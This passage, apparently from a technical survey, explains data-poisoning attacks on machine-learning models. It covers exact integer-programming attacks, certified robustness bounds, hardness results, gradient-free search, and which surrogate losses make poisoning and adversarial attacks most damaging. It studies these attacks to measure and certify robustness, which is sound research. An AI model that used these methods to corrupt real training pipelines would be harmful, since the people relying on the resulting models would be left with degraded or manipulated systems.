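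Integer programming can rule out many combinations without trying them. A mixed-integer program is a constrained optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value. Sosnin and colleagues express the edits, the training run and the test as a single mixed-integer program. The following version is for a linear classifier with labels 0 and 1.

**The edits.** For each training sample $i$, a variable $a_i$ is 1 if the attacker alters the sample and 0 if she does not. The altered features $\tilde{x}_i$ must satisfy

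$$x_i - \epsilon a_i \le \tilde{x}_i \le x_i + \epsilon a_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i \le n.$$

If $a_i = 0$, both sides of the first constraint equal $x_i$, so the sample is unchanged. The label $\tilde{y}_i$ is also a binary variable and must equal $y_i$ unless $a_i = 1$.

**The gradient steps.** The model's parameters after each step are variables too, and a constraint ties them to the parameters one step earlier:

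$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha}{|B_t|} \sum_{i \in B_t} g_{t,i}.$$

$B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient from sample $i$. Sosnin and colleagues train with the hinge loss because it consists of two straight pieces. A 0-or-1 variable $h_{t,i}$ indicates which piece applies. If the margin is below 1, then $h_{t,i} = 1$ and the gradient is $-(2\tilde{y}_i - 1)\,\tilde{x}_i$. Otherwise $h_{t,i}$ and the gradient are both zero. Some constraints are quadratic because the margin depends on the product of the parameters and the features, and the solver has to find both.

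**The test predictions.** Let $z_j$ be the trained model's score on test sample $j$, and let $L$ and $U$ be numbers known in advance to lie below and above every possible score. A 0-or-1 variable $p_j$ must satisfy

$$L(1 - p_j) \;\le\; z_j \;\le\; U p_j - \tau (1 - p_j),$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny positive number that breaks ties. Setting $p_j = 1$ forces the score to be zero or more, and $p_j = 0$ forces it to be negative, so $p_j$ always equals the predicted label. The objective is then

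$$\max \sum_{j:\, y_j = 1} (1 - p_j) + \sum_{j:\, y_j = 0} p_j,$$

which is exactly the number of test errors. The jump that leaves gradient ascent with nothing to follow has become an ordinary whole-number variable.

### Attacks and guarantees from the same solver

Integer programming solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and cannot lower the maximum. It then splits the problem in two by fixing one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and repeats this within each branch. If a branch's relaxed maximum is no higher than the value of an attack already found, the solver discards the branch and all the combinations in it.

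At any moment the solver has a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case number of errors. The lower bound is the error count of a primal solution, which satisfies all the constraints and is therefore a real poisoned training set. The upper bound is called the dual bound. If there are 40 test samples, the best attack so far causes 7 errors and the dual bound is 12, then the worst-case accuracy lies between 70% and 82.5%. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has proved that its best attack is optimal.

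The constants $L$ and $U$ strongly affect how quickly the bounds meet. Suppose a test sample of class 1 has a score of 1, so the model classifies it correctly. If $U = 100$, the relaxed problem allows $p_j$ to be about 0.01, which counts the sample as 0.99 of an error. If $U = 2$, the sample counts as half an error. Sosnin and colleagues solve smaller problems first to get tighter constants. On the Iris data, with an attacker who could replace 8 of the 80 training samples, the tighter constants made the dual bound fall faster but hardly helped the solver find better attacks. A separate local search, which swaps a few poisoned samples for clean ones and retrains, found the good attacks quickly.

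All of these experiments used a single linear layer and at most one hour per problem:

| Dataset | Task | Training samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | classification | 80 | 20 |
| Halfmoons | classification | 100 | 40 |
| Diabetes | regression | 320 | 89 |

For label flipping on Halfmoons, the solver proved attacks optimal only when they used fewer than six flips. With more flips it ran out of time, though its dual bound was still a valid guarantee. The local search can also prove optimality by trying every combination, but only up to about four flips, so the full integer program proved optimality for perhaps one more flip than exhaustive search.

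On the larger Diabetes dataset, the solver found an optimal attack that altered 50 labels. The objective was the total training loss over the run, and the squared-error loss needs no 0-or-1 variables. The data and the task also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the discrete parts of the classification problem cause much of the difficulty.

The number of these discrete parts grows with every training step. In the basic encoding, the Iris problem has 320 variables for the hinge loss (80 samples in each of 4 passes), 160 for the edits and 20 for the test predictions. A neural network may also contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged. Each unit needs another variable for every sample in every pass. With only 100 units, a single pass over 40,000 images would add 4 million variables.

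The proofs also hold only for one seed and one order of the data. This matters less for a linear model trained until it converges on a unique solution than for a neural network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a gap of 83 percentage points in certified robustness between the best and worst of 10 seeds, though it studied guarantees against altered test inputs, not poisoned training data. For ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, it cites a gap of 0.5 points across 50 seeds.

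### What complexity theory rules out

Better solvers will extend these limits, but complexity theory suggests that no algorithm will remove them entirely. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in a large class called NP. Most researchers believe that some of these problems have no fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, so a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

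Minimising the 0-1 loss is hard even without an attacker. A linear classifier that fits every training sample is easy to find if one exists. Otherwise, no fast algorithm can guarantee a linear classifier whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, unless P = NP. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) builds on this result. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that achieving any non-trivial guarantee remains NP-hard even when the classifier is compared only with very simple rules, such as "features 1 and 4 are both present".

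*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that these theorems apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms that may return any kind of classifier, the known hardness results rest on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

They also describe the trainer's problem, since it is the trainer who wants few errors. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a hardness result for the attacker's problem. The attacker wants one test point to receive a particular label and can only flip training labels. The problem is to find the fewest flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point that label. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

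If the attacker chooses a linear classifier that gives the test point the desired label, and flips every training label it gets wrong, the classifier then fits the whole training set. The fewest flips needed therefore equals the fewest training errors of any such classifier, so the attacker is minimising 0-1 loss on the original training set with the extra condition that the test point gets the desired label.

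The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Each node becomes a negative training sample with a single feature of its own. Each link becomes a positive sample with the features of its two nodes plus one extra feature. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative.

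Suppose the classifier adds up the weights of the features that are present. The extra feature must then have a negative weight, so a link's sample can be positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight. But a node with a positive weight no longer fits its negative label, so the attacker has to flip that label. She could flip the link's label instead, but flipping the label of one of its nodes also takes one flip and may cover other links too. The minimum number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for three nodes linked in a triangle.

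The published proof needs a small change if the classifier may add a constant to the sum. A classifier with a weight of 1 on every feature and a constant of −2 fits every sample and the test point without any flips. Adding enough copies of a sample with no features, all labelled positive, fixes this because they stop the constant from being negative.

The theorem covers one test point and establishes only whether a suitable classifier exists, not whether training would find it. Gupta and colleagues also compute bounds on the number of flips. To get a lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve an integer program for each and add up the results. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier with an ordinary loss such as the hinge loss, and count its errors on the original samples. So even here, they need a surrogate loss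 for what the exact method cannot do. On a letter-recognition dataset with 1,335 training samples, the average lower bound was 0.68 flips and the average upper bound was 38.16. When they flipped the labels that gave the upper bound and trained new classifiers, the test point got the desired label only 55% of the time.

Hardness of this kind does not protect a model, because it concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, and an attacker may be satisfied with much less. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that a polynomial-time attack exists against any learning algorithm. The attacker picks a bad outcome, such as an error on a particular test sample, that already has a constant probability of happening. By replacing on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ training samples with other correctly labelled ones, she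 can raise that probability to nearly 1. This attack targets the bad outcome directly, without a surrogate, but a polynomial-time attack can still require an impractical amount of computation.

### Searching without gradients

Gradient-free methods learn about the objective by evaluating it at separate points. A typical example is the estimator that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, use for poisoning attacks. If $z$ contains $r$ numbers the attacker may change, the estimator draws $q$ random directions $u_k$ of length 1 and computes

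$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{r\,\big[F(z + \mu u_k) - F(z)\big]}{\mu}\, u_k.$$

On average, $\hat{g}$ equals the gradient of a smoothed objective, which replaces $F(z)$ with its mean over a ball of radius $\mu$ around $z$. The smoothed version of a step function can have a nonzero gradient where the original is flat, so this method can in principle be applied to accuracy itself.

The estimate then depends heavily on the choice of $\mu$. In the threshold example, with the attacker again moving the training point at 2, a step of $\mu = 0.5$ in either direction leaves accuracy at 6/6, so the estimate is zero. With $\mu = 2$, accuracy falls on the left and stays the same on the right, so an attacker following the estimate correctly moves left. With $\mu = 4$, accuracy falls equally on both sides, so the estimate is zero again.

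The method also needs a very large number of training runs when there are many variables. Liu and colleagues show that the error of the estimate contains a term proportional to $r/q$, the number of variables divided by the number of random directions, so the number of directions, and with it the number of training runs, has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. With the three million variables in Engstrom and colleagues' attack, the slope along a single random direction is typically only about 1/1,750 of the slope along the gradient, because the two directions are almost perpendicular.

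Other gradient-free methods reach their limits even sooner, according to Liu and colleagues. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next point to try, but it rarely works with more than a few variables. Evolutionary methods that evolve both sides of a min-max problem together may oscillate without converging. The standard Python version of COBYLA, a solver that needs no derivatives, accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than the number of pixel values in one ImageNet picture.

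Gradient-free poisoning has nevertheless succeeded in experiments. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) compares two versions of an attack that poisons 15% of the training samples. One uses gradients and details of the victim model, while the other uses only the model's outputs. Over 10 random trials, both lowered test accuracy substantially and by similar amounts.

This experiment shows that an attacker can do without gradients, but the attack still uses a surrogate, because it searches for a high loss and uses accuracy only to measure the result. Liu and colleagues likewise assume a differentiable objective. Their method avoids full retraining by alternating between one small change to the poisoned data and one small change to the model. This saves a great deal of computation, but the attacker never sees the accuracy of a fully trained model during the search.

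An attacker who retrained fully would have to deal with random variation between runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) repeated the same CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

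The effect of a single edit is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.15 points. The 1,000 poisoned images in Engstrom and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 14 points, or 0.014 points per image on average. If each image had that effect and the noise were the same as in Jordan's experiment, the attacker would need about 900 runs with the image and 900 without it for the difference to exceed twice its standard error.

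Using the same seed for both runs does not reliably help, because even a tiny change can alter the course of training. More validation data would help, because Jordan found that most of the variation comes from the limited size of the test set. The variance over the whole population of images was about 20 times smaller. Even with unlimited validation data, the attacker would therefore need about 46 runs of each kind, or 92 in total, to measure the effect of one image.

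### Bounds that cover every attack

Certification methods give up on finding an attack and compute only an upper bound on the damage.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every model parameter. Before training, the two limits are equal. At each step, the method works out how far any permitted edit could push the gradient, given every parameter value still possible at that point, and widens the limits accordingly. Once training ends, every model the attacker could have produced lies inside a box $[\theta^L, \theta^U]$, so

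$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J(A(D')) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in [\theta^L, \theta^U]} J(\theta),$$

where $J$ can be the number of test errors. It need not be smooth. To certify one prediction, the method checks that the correct class has the highest score for every $\theta$ in the box.

The box also contains many models that no attack could produce, partly because the method assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, even if no single edit could push them all that way at once. The errors also grow with every step. Suppose a parameter $\theta$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient is $\theta$ itself, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step gives $0.9\,\theta$, which lies between 0.81 and 0.99, so the true range narrows from a width of 0.2 to 0.18. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms in $\theta - 0.1\,\theta$ as unrelated and gives a range from 0.79 to 1.01, which is wider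 than before. After 100 steps, the true range is about 0.000005 wide and the computed one is about 2,756 wide.

Larger batches and fewer passes through the data keep the box smaller. The method also counts the attacker's budget per batch, not across the whole dataset. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, it never gave better guarantees than Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that trains an ensemble of models (3,000 in this comparison) on separate parts of the data. Unlike that defence, the box method analyses ordinary training without changing it, and usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training alone.

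Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, use integer programming to compute exact limits for each training step, but return to a box before the next step. On a two-dimensional dataset in which every feature of every training sample could move by up to 0.01, they certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% and 71.5% for two earlier methods. For changes of 0.001 or less, all three methods certified about the same accuracy. The extra precision takes more computation, because each step requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter. With batches of 100, raising the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of branches the solver explored in the first two steps from 116 to 174,552.

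A certificate can be so loose that it guarantees nothing. In every setting where Sosnin and colleagues tested their exact method, the earlier certification methods guaranteed an accuracy of only 0%, which they attribute to the small datasets, where each poisoned sample has more influence.

Certificates are still useful alongside attacks based on surrogates. The attacker can train on her poisoned data and count the test errors. This count is a lower bound on the errors that the worst possible attack would cause, however she found the data. If it is close to the certificate's upper bound, we know the robustness of the training pipeline almost exactly. If the two are far apart, either the attack is weak or the certificate is loose.

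Surrogates can also help the exact method. Any poisoned training set within the budget is a feasible solution, so a solver can start from an attack found with a smooth surrogate loss, then try to improve it or prove it optimal. For a linear model and a hundred samples, an attacker can maximise the error count itself and sometimes prove that the result is optimal. For a neural network trained on 40,000 images, she needs a surrogate because direct methods would take too long, not because accuracy is impossible to optimise.

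## Loss surrogates and when they part from accuracy

The most common substitute for the number of test errors is a smooth loss on clean validation data. With $m$ validation samples and a loss $\ell$ such as hinge loss or cross-entropy, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(x_j, y_j; A(D')\big).$$

The budget and the training map stay the same, and only the quantity inside the sum changes. If training is smooth enough, the attacker can differentiate this objective through the training run and follow its gradient. The gradient points towards a higher loss, which usually but not always means more errors.

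### Raising the loss in the threshold example

In the threshold example, the attacker moves the training point at 2 by $d$, which puts the threshold at $4 + d/6$. Suppose the budget allows a move of at most 2 in either direction. The table shows each loss summed over the six test points.

| Shift $d$ | Threshold | Errors | Total hinge loss | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.67 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.79 |
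| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.68 |

Both losses are highest at $d = -2$, where the classifier makes an error, so an attacker who maximises either one moves towards that error. Cross-entropy is slightly easier to work with because hinge loss has a kink at $d = 0$, where the test point at 3 has a margin of exactly 1. The total hinge loss is flat to the right of the kink and rises to the left. If the software sets the slope at a kink to zero, an attacker at $d = 0$ would not move.

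Suppose there is also a seventh test point at 2 that belongs to class 1, perhaps because someone mislabelled it. The classifier gets this point wrong at every threshold within the attacker's budget. The total hinge loss is now 4.30 at $d = -2$, 4.30 at $d = 0$ and 4.63 at $d = 2$, and the total cross-entropy is 3.63, 3.81 and 4.11. An attacker who maximises either loss therefore moves the threshold right, which increases the loss on the point that was already misclassified but causes no new error, although moving left would still have caused one.

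### Why raising an upper bound guarantees so little

Hinge loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, since it is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. Cross-entropy needs rescaling first, because a barely wrong prediction can have a cross-entropy of only ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by ln 2 gives an upper bound and does not change which training set maximises the loss.

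The average hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate, which is useful to someone who wants few errors. If the average is 0.05, at most 5% of the predictions are wrong. The attacker wants many errors, and a high average does not guarantee them. An average of 1.5 over 100 samples can come from 100 wrong predictions with a margin of −0.5 each, or from a single wrong prediction with a margin of −149.

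Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, turn this asymmetry into an argument about attacks on trained models. Their attacker leaves the model alone and adds a small change $\eta$ to a test input $x$. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker wants a wrong prediction, so her true objective is the 0-1 loss at $x + \eta$.
2. The 0-1 loss is discontinuous, so she maximises a smooth loss $\ell$ that bounds it from above.
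3. If $\eta^*$ maximises $\ell$, the bound implies only that the 0-1 loss at $x + \eta^*$ is no larger than $\ell$ at $x + \eta^*$.
4. The smooth loss can be arbitrarily large while the 0-1 loss is zero. Even a perfect maximiser of $\ell$ may therefore miss an error that another permitted change would have caused.

Their example has many classes, but ten are enough to illustrate it. Suppose one change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.11 = 2.21$. A second change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, which doesn't fool the model.

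With two classes, this cannot happen to a single input. The model misclassifies the input exactly when it assigns the correct class a probability below one half, so if any permitted change causes an error, the one that maximises cross-entropy does too.

The four steps also apply to poisoning because none of them depends on what the attacker edits. Replacing the altered input with the edited training set $D'$ in step 3 shows that the validation error of $A(D')$ is at most its average loss. Poisoning can also fail in a way that an attack on a single input can't, because its objective averages over many samples that share one model. The attacker can raise that average by making a few wrong predictions worse. The seventh test point is an example with only two classes.

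Raising the loss is not guaranteed to lower accuracy, but attacks that do so can still succeed. The successful attack by Engstrom and colleagues raised a validation loss of this kind. When such an attack does little damage, though, the choice of loss may be the reason.

### Replacing the upper bound with a lower bound

Robey and colleagues conclude that the defender should minimise an upper bound on the error, while the attacker should maximise a lower bound on it or an exact equivalent.

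For a single input $x$ with its own budget, the attacker can replace accuracy with an exactly equivalent objective. Let $f_k$ be the model's score for class $k$ and $y$ the correct label. For each wrong class $k$, she maximises $f_k(x + \eta) - f_y(x + \eta)$, which is differentiable if the model is, over the permitted changes $\eta$. She then takes the largest of these maxima. If it is positive, she has found an error. If it is zero or negative, no permitted change makes a wrong class outscore the correct one. The equivalence requires the true maximum for each class, which gradient ascent on a neural network may not find.

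In experiments on CIFAR-10, this attack came close to AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Across nine robust classifiers, accuracy was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under this attack than under AutoAttack, even though it took 30 steps from one starting point and AutoAttack took 100 steps with five restarts. A direct comparison with cross-entropy gave a less clear result. Robey and colleagues trained an image classifier against a 10-step attack on cross-entropy. At its best stage, the classifier kept 46.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 43.6% under the margin attack. At the end of training, the cross-entropy attack was slightly stronger, leaving 39.9% accuracy compared with 40.2% under the margin attack.

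The exact equivalent also works for targeted poisoning of one test sample, with $D'$ again replacing the altered input. It does not extend to an indiscriminate attack, because the sum of the margins does not measure the number of errors. For the original six test points, the margins sum to 9.2 at every threshold, since moving the threshold left lowers the three class 0 margins by as much as it raises the three class 1 margins. The attacker therefore again has no slope to follow.

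Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about changes to a network's weights, which are closer to poisoning because they affect every prediction at once. They replace the 0-1 loss with a function $\phi(u)$ that never exceeds it, where $u = -m$ is the highest wrong score minus the correct score and $m$ is the margin. This means $\phi(u)$ must be at most 0 when $u \le 0$ and at most 1 when $u > 0$. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(u)$, meets both conditions, rising from −1 through 0 to 1 with its steepest slope at 0. If the average of $\tanh(-m)$ over the validation set is 0.2, at least 20% of the predictions are wrong.

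In the threshold example with seven test points, the total of $\tanh(-m)$ is higher at $d = -2$ (−3.14) than at $d = 0$ or $d = 2$ (both −3.35), so the attacker now moves left and causes the error.

However, the lower bound usually gives no useful guarantee. At $d = -2$ the average is −0.45, which proves only that the error rate is at least −45%. A lower bound can be informative about a fairly accurate model only if it stays close to zero on correct predictions, and then it has almost no slope there.

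The bound that Xie and colleagues use runs into this conflict. It takes the maximum of $\phi$ over all classes, including the correct one, whose score difference from itself is zero. The maximum is therefore exactly zero for every correct prediction, and so is its slope. They restore a slope by replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation,

$$\frac{1}{\mu} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\mu \phi(f_k - f_y)},$$

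which exceeds it by at most $\log(K)/\mu$. With ten classes and $\mu = 10$, the setting they use with tanh, this costs up to 0.23. With $\mu = 1$, which they use with another choice of $\phi$, it costs up to 2.3, more than the whole range of an error rate. In practice, the benefit of a function like tanh comes mostly from how it weighs the samples against each other.

### Spending a shared budget

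The weighting matters because an indiscriminate attack has one budget for all validation samples. Suppose the attacker can make only one of three edits, each of which changes the margin of a single validation sample. The table shows how much each edit would raise each objective.

| Change in margin | New errors | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss | Negative tanh of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
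| −2 to −6 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 to −0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 4.00 | 0.24 |

Only the edit that moves the margin $m$ from 0.3 to −0.1 causes an error. An attacker who maximises hinge loss or cross-entropy uses her budget on the sample that was already wrong. The Carlini-Wagner loss equals $-m$ for correct predictions and zero for wrong ones, so she gains nothing by editing a sample that is already wrong, but here she maximises it by editing a confident prediction that stays correct. Of the four objectives, only the negative tanh of the margin rises most for the edit that causes the error.

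Geisler and colleagues found this problem in their attacks on graphs, where a single budget of added and removed links covers all nodes. On large graphs, they often saw cross-entropy rise while accuracy stayed the same. In some runs, accuracy fell in the first steps and then recovered almost fully, although cross-entropy kept rising. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, the budget was 1% of the number of links in the graph, and the attack used much of it on nodes that the model already misclassified.

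The effect was strongest for a single-layer network on a directed graph, where each changed link affects one node, and weaker for deeper networks on undirected graphs, where a link affects several nodes. In poisoning, each edit can affect every prediction through the shared parameters, so the waste may also be smaller.

To avoid this waste, Geisler and colleagues require two properties of a surrogate loss:

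- Its slope is zero for samples that the model already gets wrong.
- Among correctly classified samples, it is steepest for those closest to the decision boundary.

They prove that these properties are sufficient if the attacked nodes are independent, so that an edit against one does not affect another, and if the budget needed to flip a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. Under these assumptions, an attacker causes the largest possible number of errors by attacking nodes in order of slope, steepest first, until the budget runs out.

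The proof works because every flipped node counts as one error, so the best plan is to start with the nodes that take the fewest edits to flip. If four nodes take 1, 2, 3 and 6 edits and the budget is 6 edits, this plan flips three nodes, whereas starting with the node that takes 6 edits flips only one. Geisler and colleagues also give a version in which the margin determines the number of edits needed only on average.

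Cross-entropy fails the first requirement because its slope is steepest for predictions that are already badly wrong. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on those nodes. The Carlini-Wagner loss fails the second requirement because its slope is the same for every correct prediction, so the attacker may use the whole budget on nodes the model classifies confidently, without flipping any of them.

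The independence assumption almost never holds in poisoning. In the threshold example, the test points at 3.8 and 4.5 are the two closest to the boundary, but flipping one requires moving the threshold left and flipping the other requires moving it right. Picking samples one by one, starting with the easiest to flip, is therefore not always optimal. The two properties are still sensible guidance for an attack with a small shared budget, but the proof does not cover such an attack.

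### Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin

One loss with both properties, at least for two classes, is masked cross-entropy. It averages cross-entropy over only the samples that the model currently classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \frac{1}{|V^+|} \sum_{i \in V^+} -\log p_i,$$

where $V^+$ is the set of correctly classified samples and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct label for sample $i$.

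Masked cross-entropy worked well in a greedy attack, which repeatedly flips the links with the largest gradients. Geisler and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy on PubMed twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did, and elsewhere in the paper they put the gain in strength at more than 200%. But masked cross-entropy hardly improved their projected gradient attack, which adjusts the probabilities of all possible edits together.

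Their explanation is that masking makes predictions flip back and forth. After each gradient step, the attack lowers all link probabilities by the same amount to get back within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, its loss has zero slope, so the link that caused the error gains no probability from the gradient step but still loses some in the correction. After a few rounds the node is classified correctly again. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same weakness, and accuracy under it oscillated around 70% in one experiment.

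Something similar happens in the threshold example. The gradient of masked cross-entropy at $d = 0$ points left, as it should. At $d = -1.2$ the test point at 3.8 is misclassified and drops out of the average. The gradient over the remaining points is towards a higher threshold, so the next step moves right and undoes the error. The loss also falls from 0.28 at $d = 0$ to 0.21 at $d = -2$, so an attacker who kept the training set with the highest masked loss would discard the one that worked. She has to compare training sets by counting errors instead.

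Geisler and colleagues therefore relax their requirements. The loss should still level off for predictions that are badly wrong, but it should keep some slope on both sides of the boundary and be steepest near it. The attack then pushes a flipped sample a safe distance past the boundary before the slope fades. The negative tanh of the margin, which they call the tanh margin, has this shape:

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{k \neq y} f_k - f_y\Big) = -\tanh(m).$$

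In the threshold example, the surrogate's gradient still points left after the test point at 3.8 is misclassified, so the attacker continues to the limit of her budget at $d = -2$.

Geisler and colleagues compared seven losses on PubMed. Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin were stronger than the other five, so the researchers then used masked cross-entropy in greedy attacks and the tanh margin elsewhere. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that does not use the links.

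Geisler and colleagues did not retrain the models in any of these comparisons of losses, so the results concern altered inputs, not poisoning. They did retrain models in a separate experiment on attacks against single nodes, but it compared attack algorithms rather than losses. Retraining on the edited graph sometimes made those attacks more successful and sometimes less. With the smallest budget, the attacks' success rate against a standard graph network rose from 38% to 46% on one citation graph and fell from 92% to 82% on a larger one. Edits made against a fixed model can therefore still work after retraining, but this doesn't show that the tanh margin would keep its advantage over cross-entropy.

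Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, extend the idea to samples with several labels. In their test data, each account in a network of payments has 11 yes-or-no labels for patterns such as cycles of transfers. A margin between the best wrong class and the correct class makes no sense here, because several labels can be true at once. Their attacker minimises

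$$\frac{1}{NC} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sigma\big((2y_{ic} - 1)\, z_{ic}\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

where $z_{ic}$ is the model's score for label $c$ on account $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not. The factor $2y_{ic} - 1$ turns the score into a margin. Since $\sigma(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh(a/2))$, this is the tanh margin applied to each label separately, apart from scaling.

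The attack redirected 10% of the payments, which lowered the model's average detection score from 99% to about 80%. It did more damage than random redirection on almost every pattern. The model's parameters again stayed fixed. Because the attack was compared with random edits, the result is not evidence that this loss is better than cross-entropy.

The detection score also differs from accuracy, because it summarises precision and recall over all decision thresholds. The surrogate instead concentrates on scores near zero, the threshold for a single yes-or-no decision. Heijmans and colleagues partly compensated for this mismatch at the end of the attack by drawing 25 sets of edits from the optimised probabilities and keeping the set that lowered the detection score most. This comparison needs no gradient, but in poisoning each candidate set would need its own training run.

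### Vanishing gradients

Losses that level off give almost no gradient where they are nearly flat. The slope of the tanh margin is about 0.0002 at a margin of 5 and 0.000000008 at a margin of 10. The slope of cross-entropy also shrinks as correct predictions become more confident, but much more slowly, to about 0.007 and 0.00005 at the same margins. If a model correctly classifies nearly all validation samples with large margins, an attack that optimises the tanh margin may make little progress.

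Xie and colleagues raise this objection against tanh. They point out that a flat region is harmless for predictions that are already wrong, because those samples simply stay wrong. It is harmful for confident correct predictions, which the attacker may then be unable to change. They suggest another lower bound,

$$\phi(u) = 1 - \log\big(1 + e^{\gamma - u}\big), \qquad \gamma = \log(e - 1) \approx 0.54,$$

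which levels off only on the wrong side. On the correct side, its slope approaches 1 as predictions become more confident.

This solves the problem by no longer favouring samples near the boundary. The new function rises by 3.81 for the edit that lowers a margin from 5 to 1, but by only 0.26 for the edit from 0.3 to −0.1, which causes an error. An attacker with a small shared budget would waste it on confident samples, as with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

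Stretching the tanh has a similar drawback. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues use $\tanh(\alpha u)$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, which still has a slope of 0.04 at a margin of 10. The three edits in the table would then raise the objective by 0.34, 0.04 and 0.36, so the useful edit ranks last.

The best compromise probably depends on how far the attacker's budget lets her move the margins. If she can shift most of them a long way, she needs a gradient on confident samples. If she can flip only the samples nearest the boundary, the sharper tanh suits her better. Xie and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter, because they use the perturbations to train better classifiers. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.93% with tanh and 95.88% with the other function, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

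### Consistency

Bounds compare the surrogate with the true objective at every model, while consistency concerns only the limit. A surrogate is consistent if optimising it ever more closely also brings the true objective to its optimum. In ordinary training with two classes, theorists have proved consistency for convex losses of the margin, provided that the trainer can choose among all possible functions.

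Maximising a loss such as cross-entropy is not consistent, meaning that it need not maximise the error rate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the average can grow towards infinity even if the loss increases on only one misclassified validation sample. The average of $\tanh(-m)$ avoids this problem because it approaches its upper limit of 1 only if every sample is misclassified.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found inconsistent surrogates in a related problem. To learn how badly a model might fail on new data, researchers sometimes train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar data (the source) and disagree with it as often as possible on new data (the target). The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source. Like a poisoning attacker,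 the researcher wants to maximise a count of mismatches but has to use a smooth loss instead.

Marchant and colleagues examined surrogates that combine cross-entropy on the source with a loss that rewards disagreement on the target, and proved that two published versions are not consistent. One averages $-\log p_k$ over all classes $k$ except the one the first model predicts, where $p_k$ is the probability that the critic gives to class $k$.

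The surrogate can fail when there are ten classes and an input has a density of 0.4 in the source and 0.6 in the target. The critic should disagree with the first model on this input, because disagreeing gains 0.6 and loses 0.4. But the surrogate is lowest when the critic gives the first model's class a probability of 0.4 and splits the other 0.6 equally among the other nine classes, or about 0.067 each. The first model's class still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees. More data or longer training would not help, since this is the exact optimum of the surrogate. As in the ten-class example of Robey and colleagues, a class can have a low probability and still be the most likely one.

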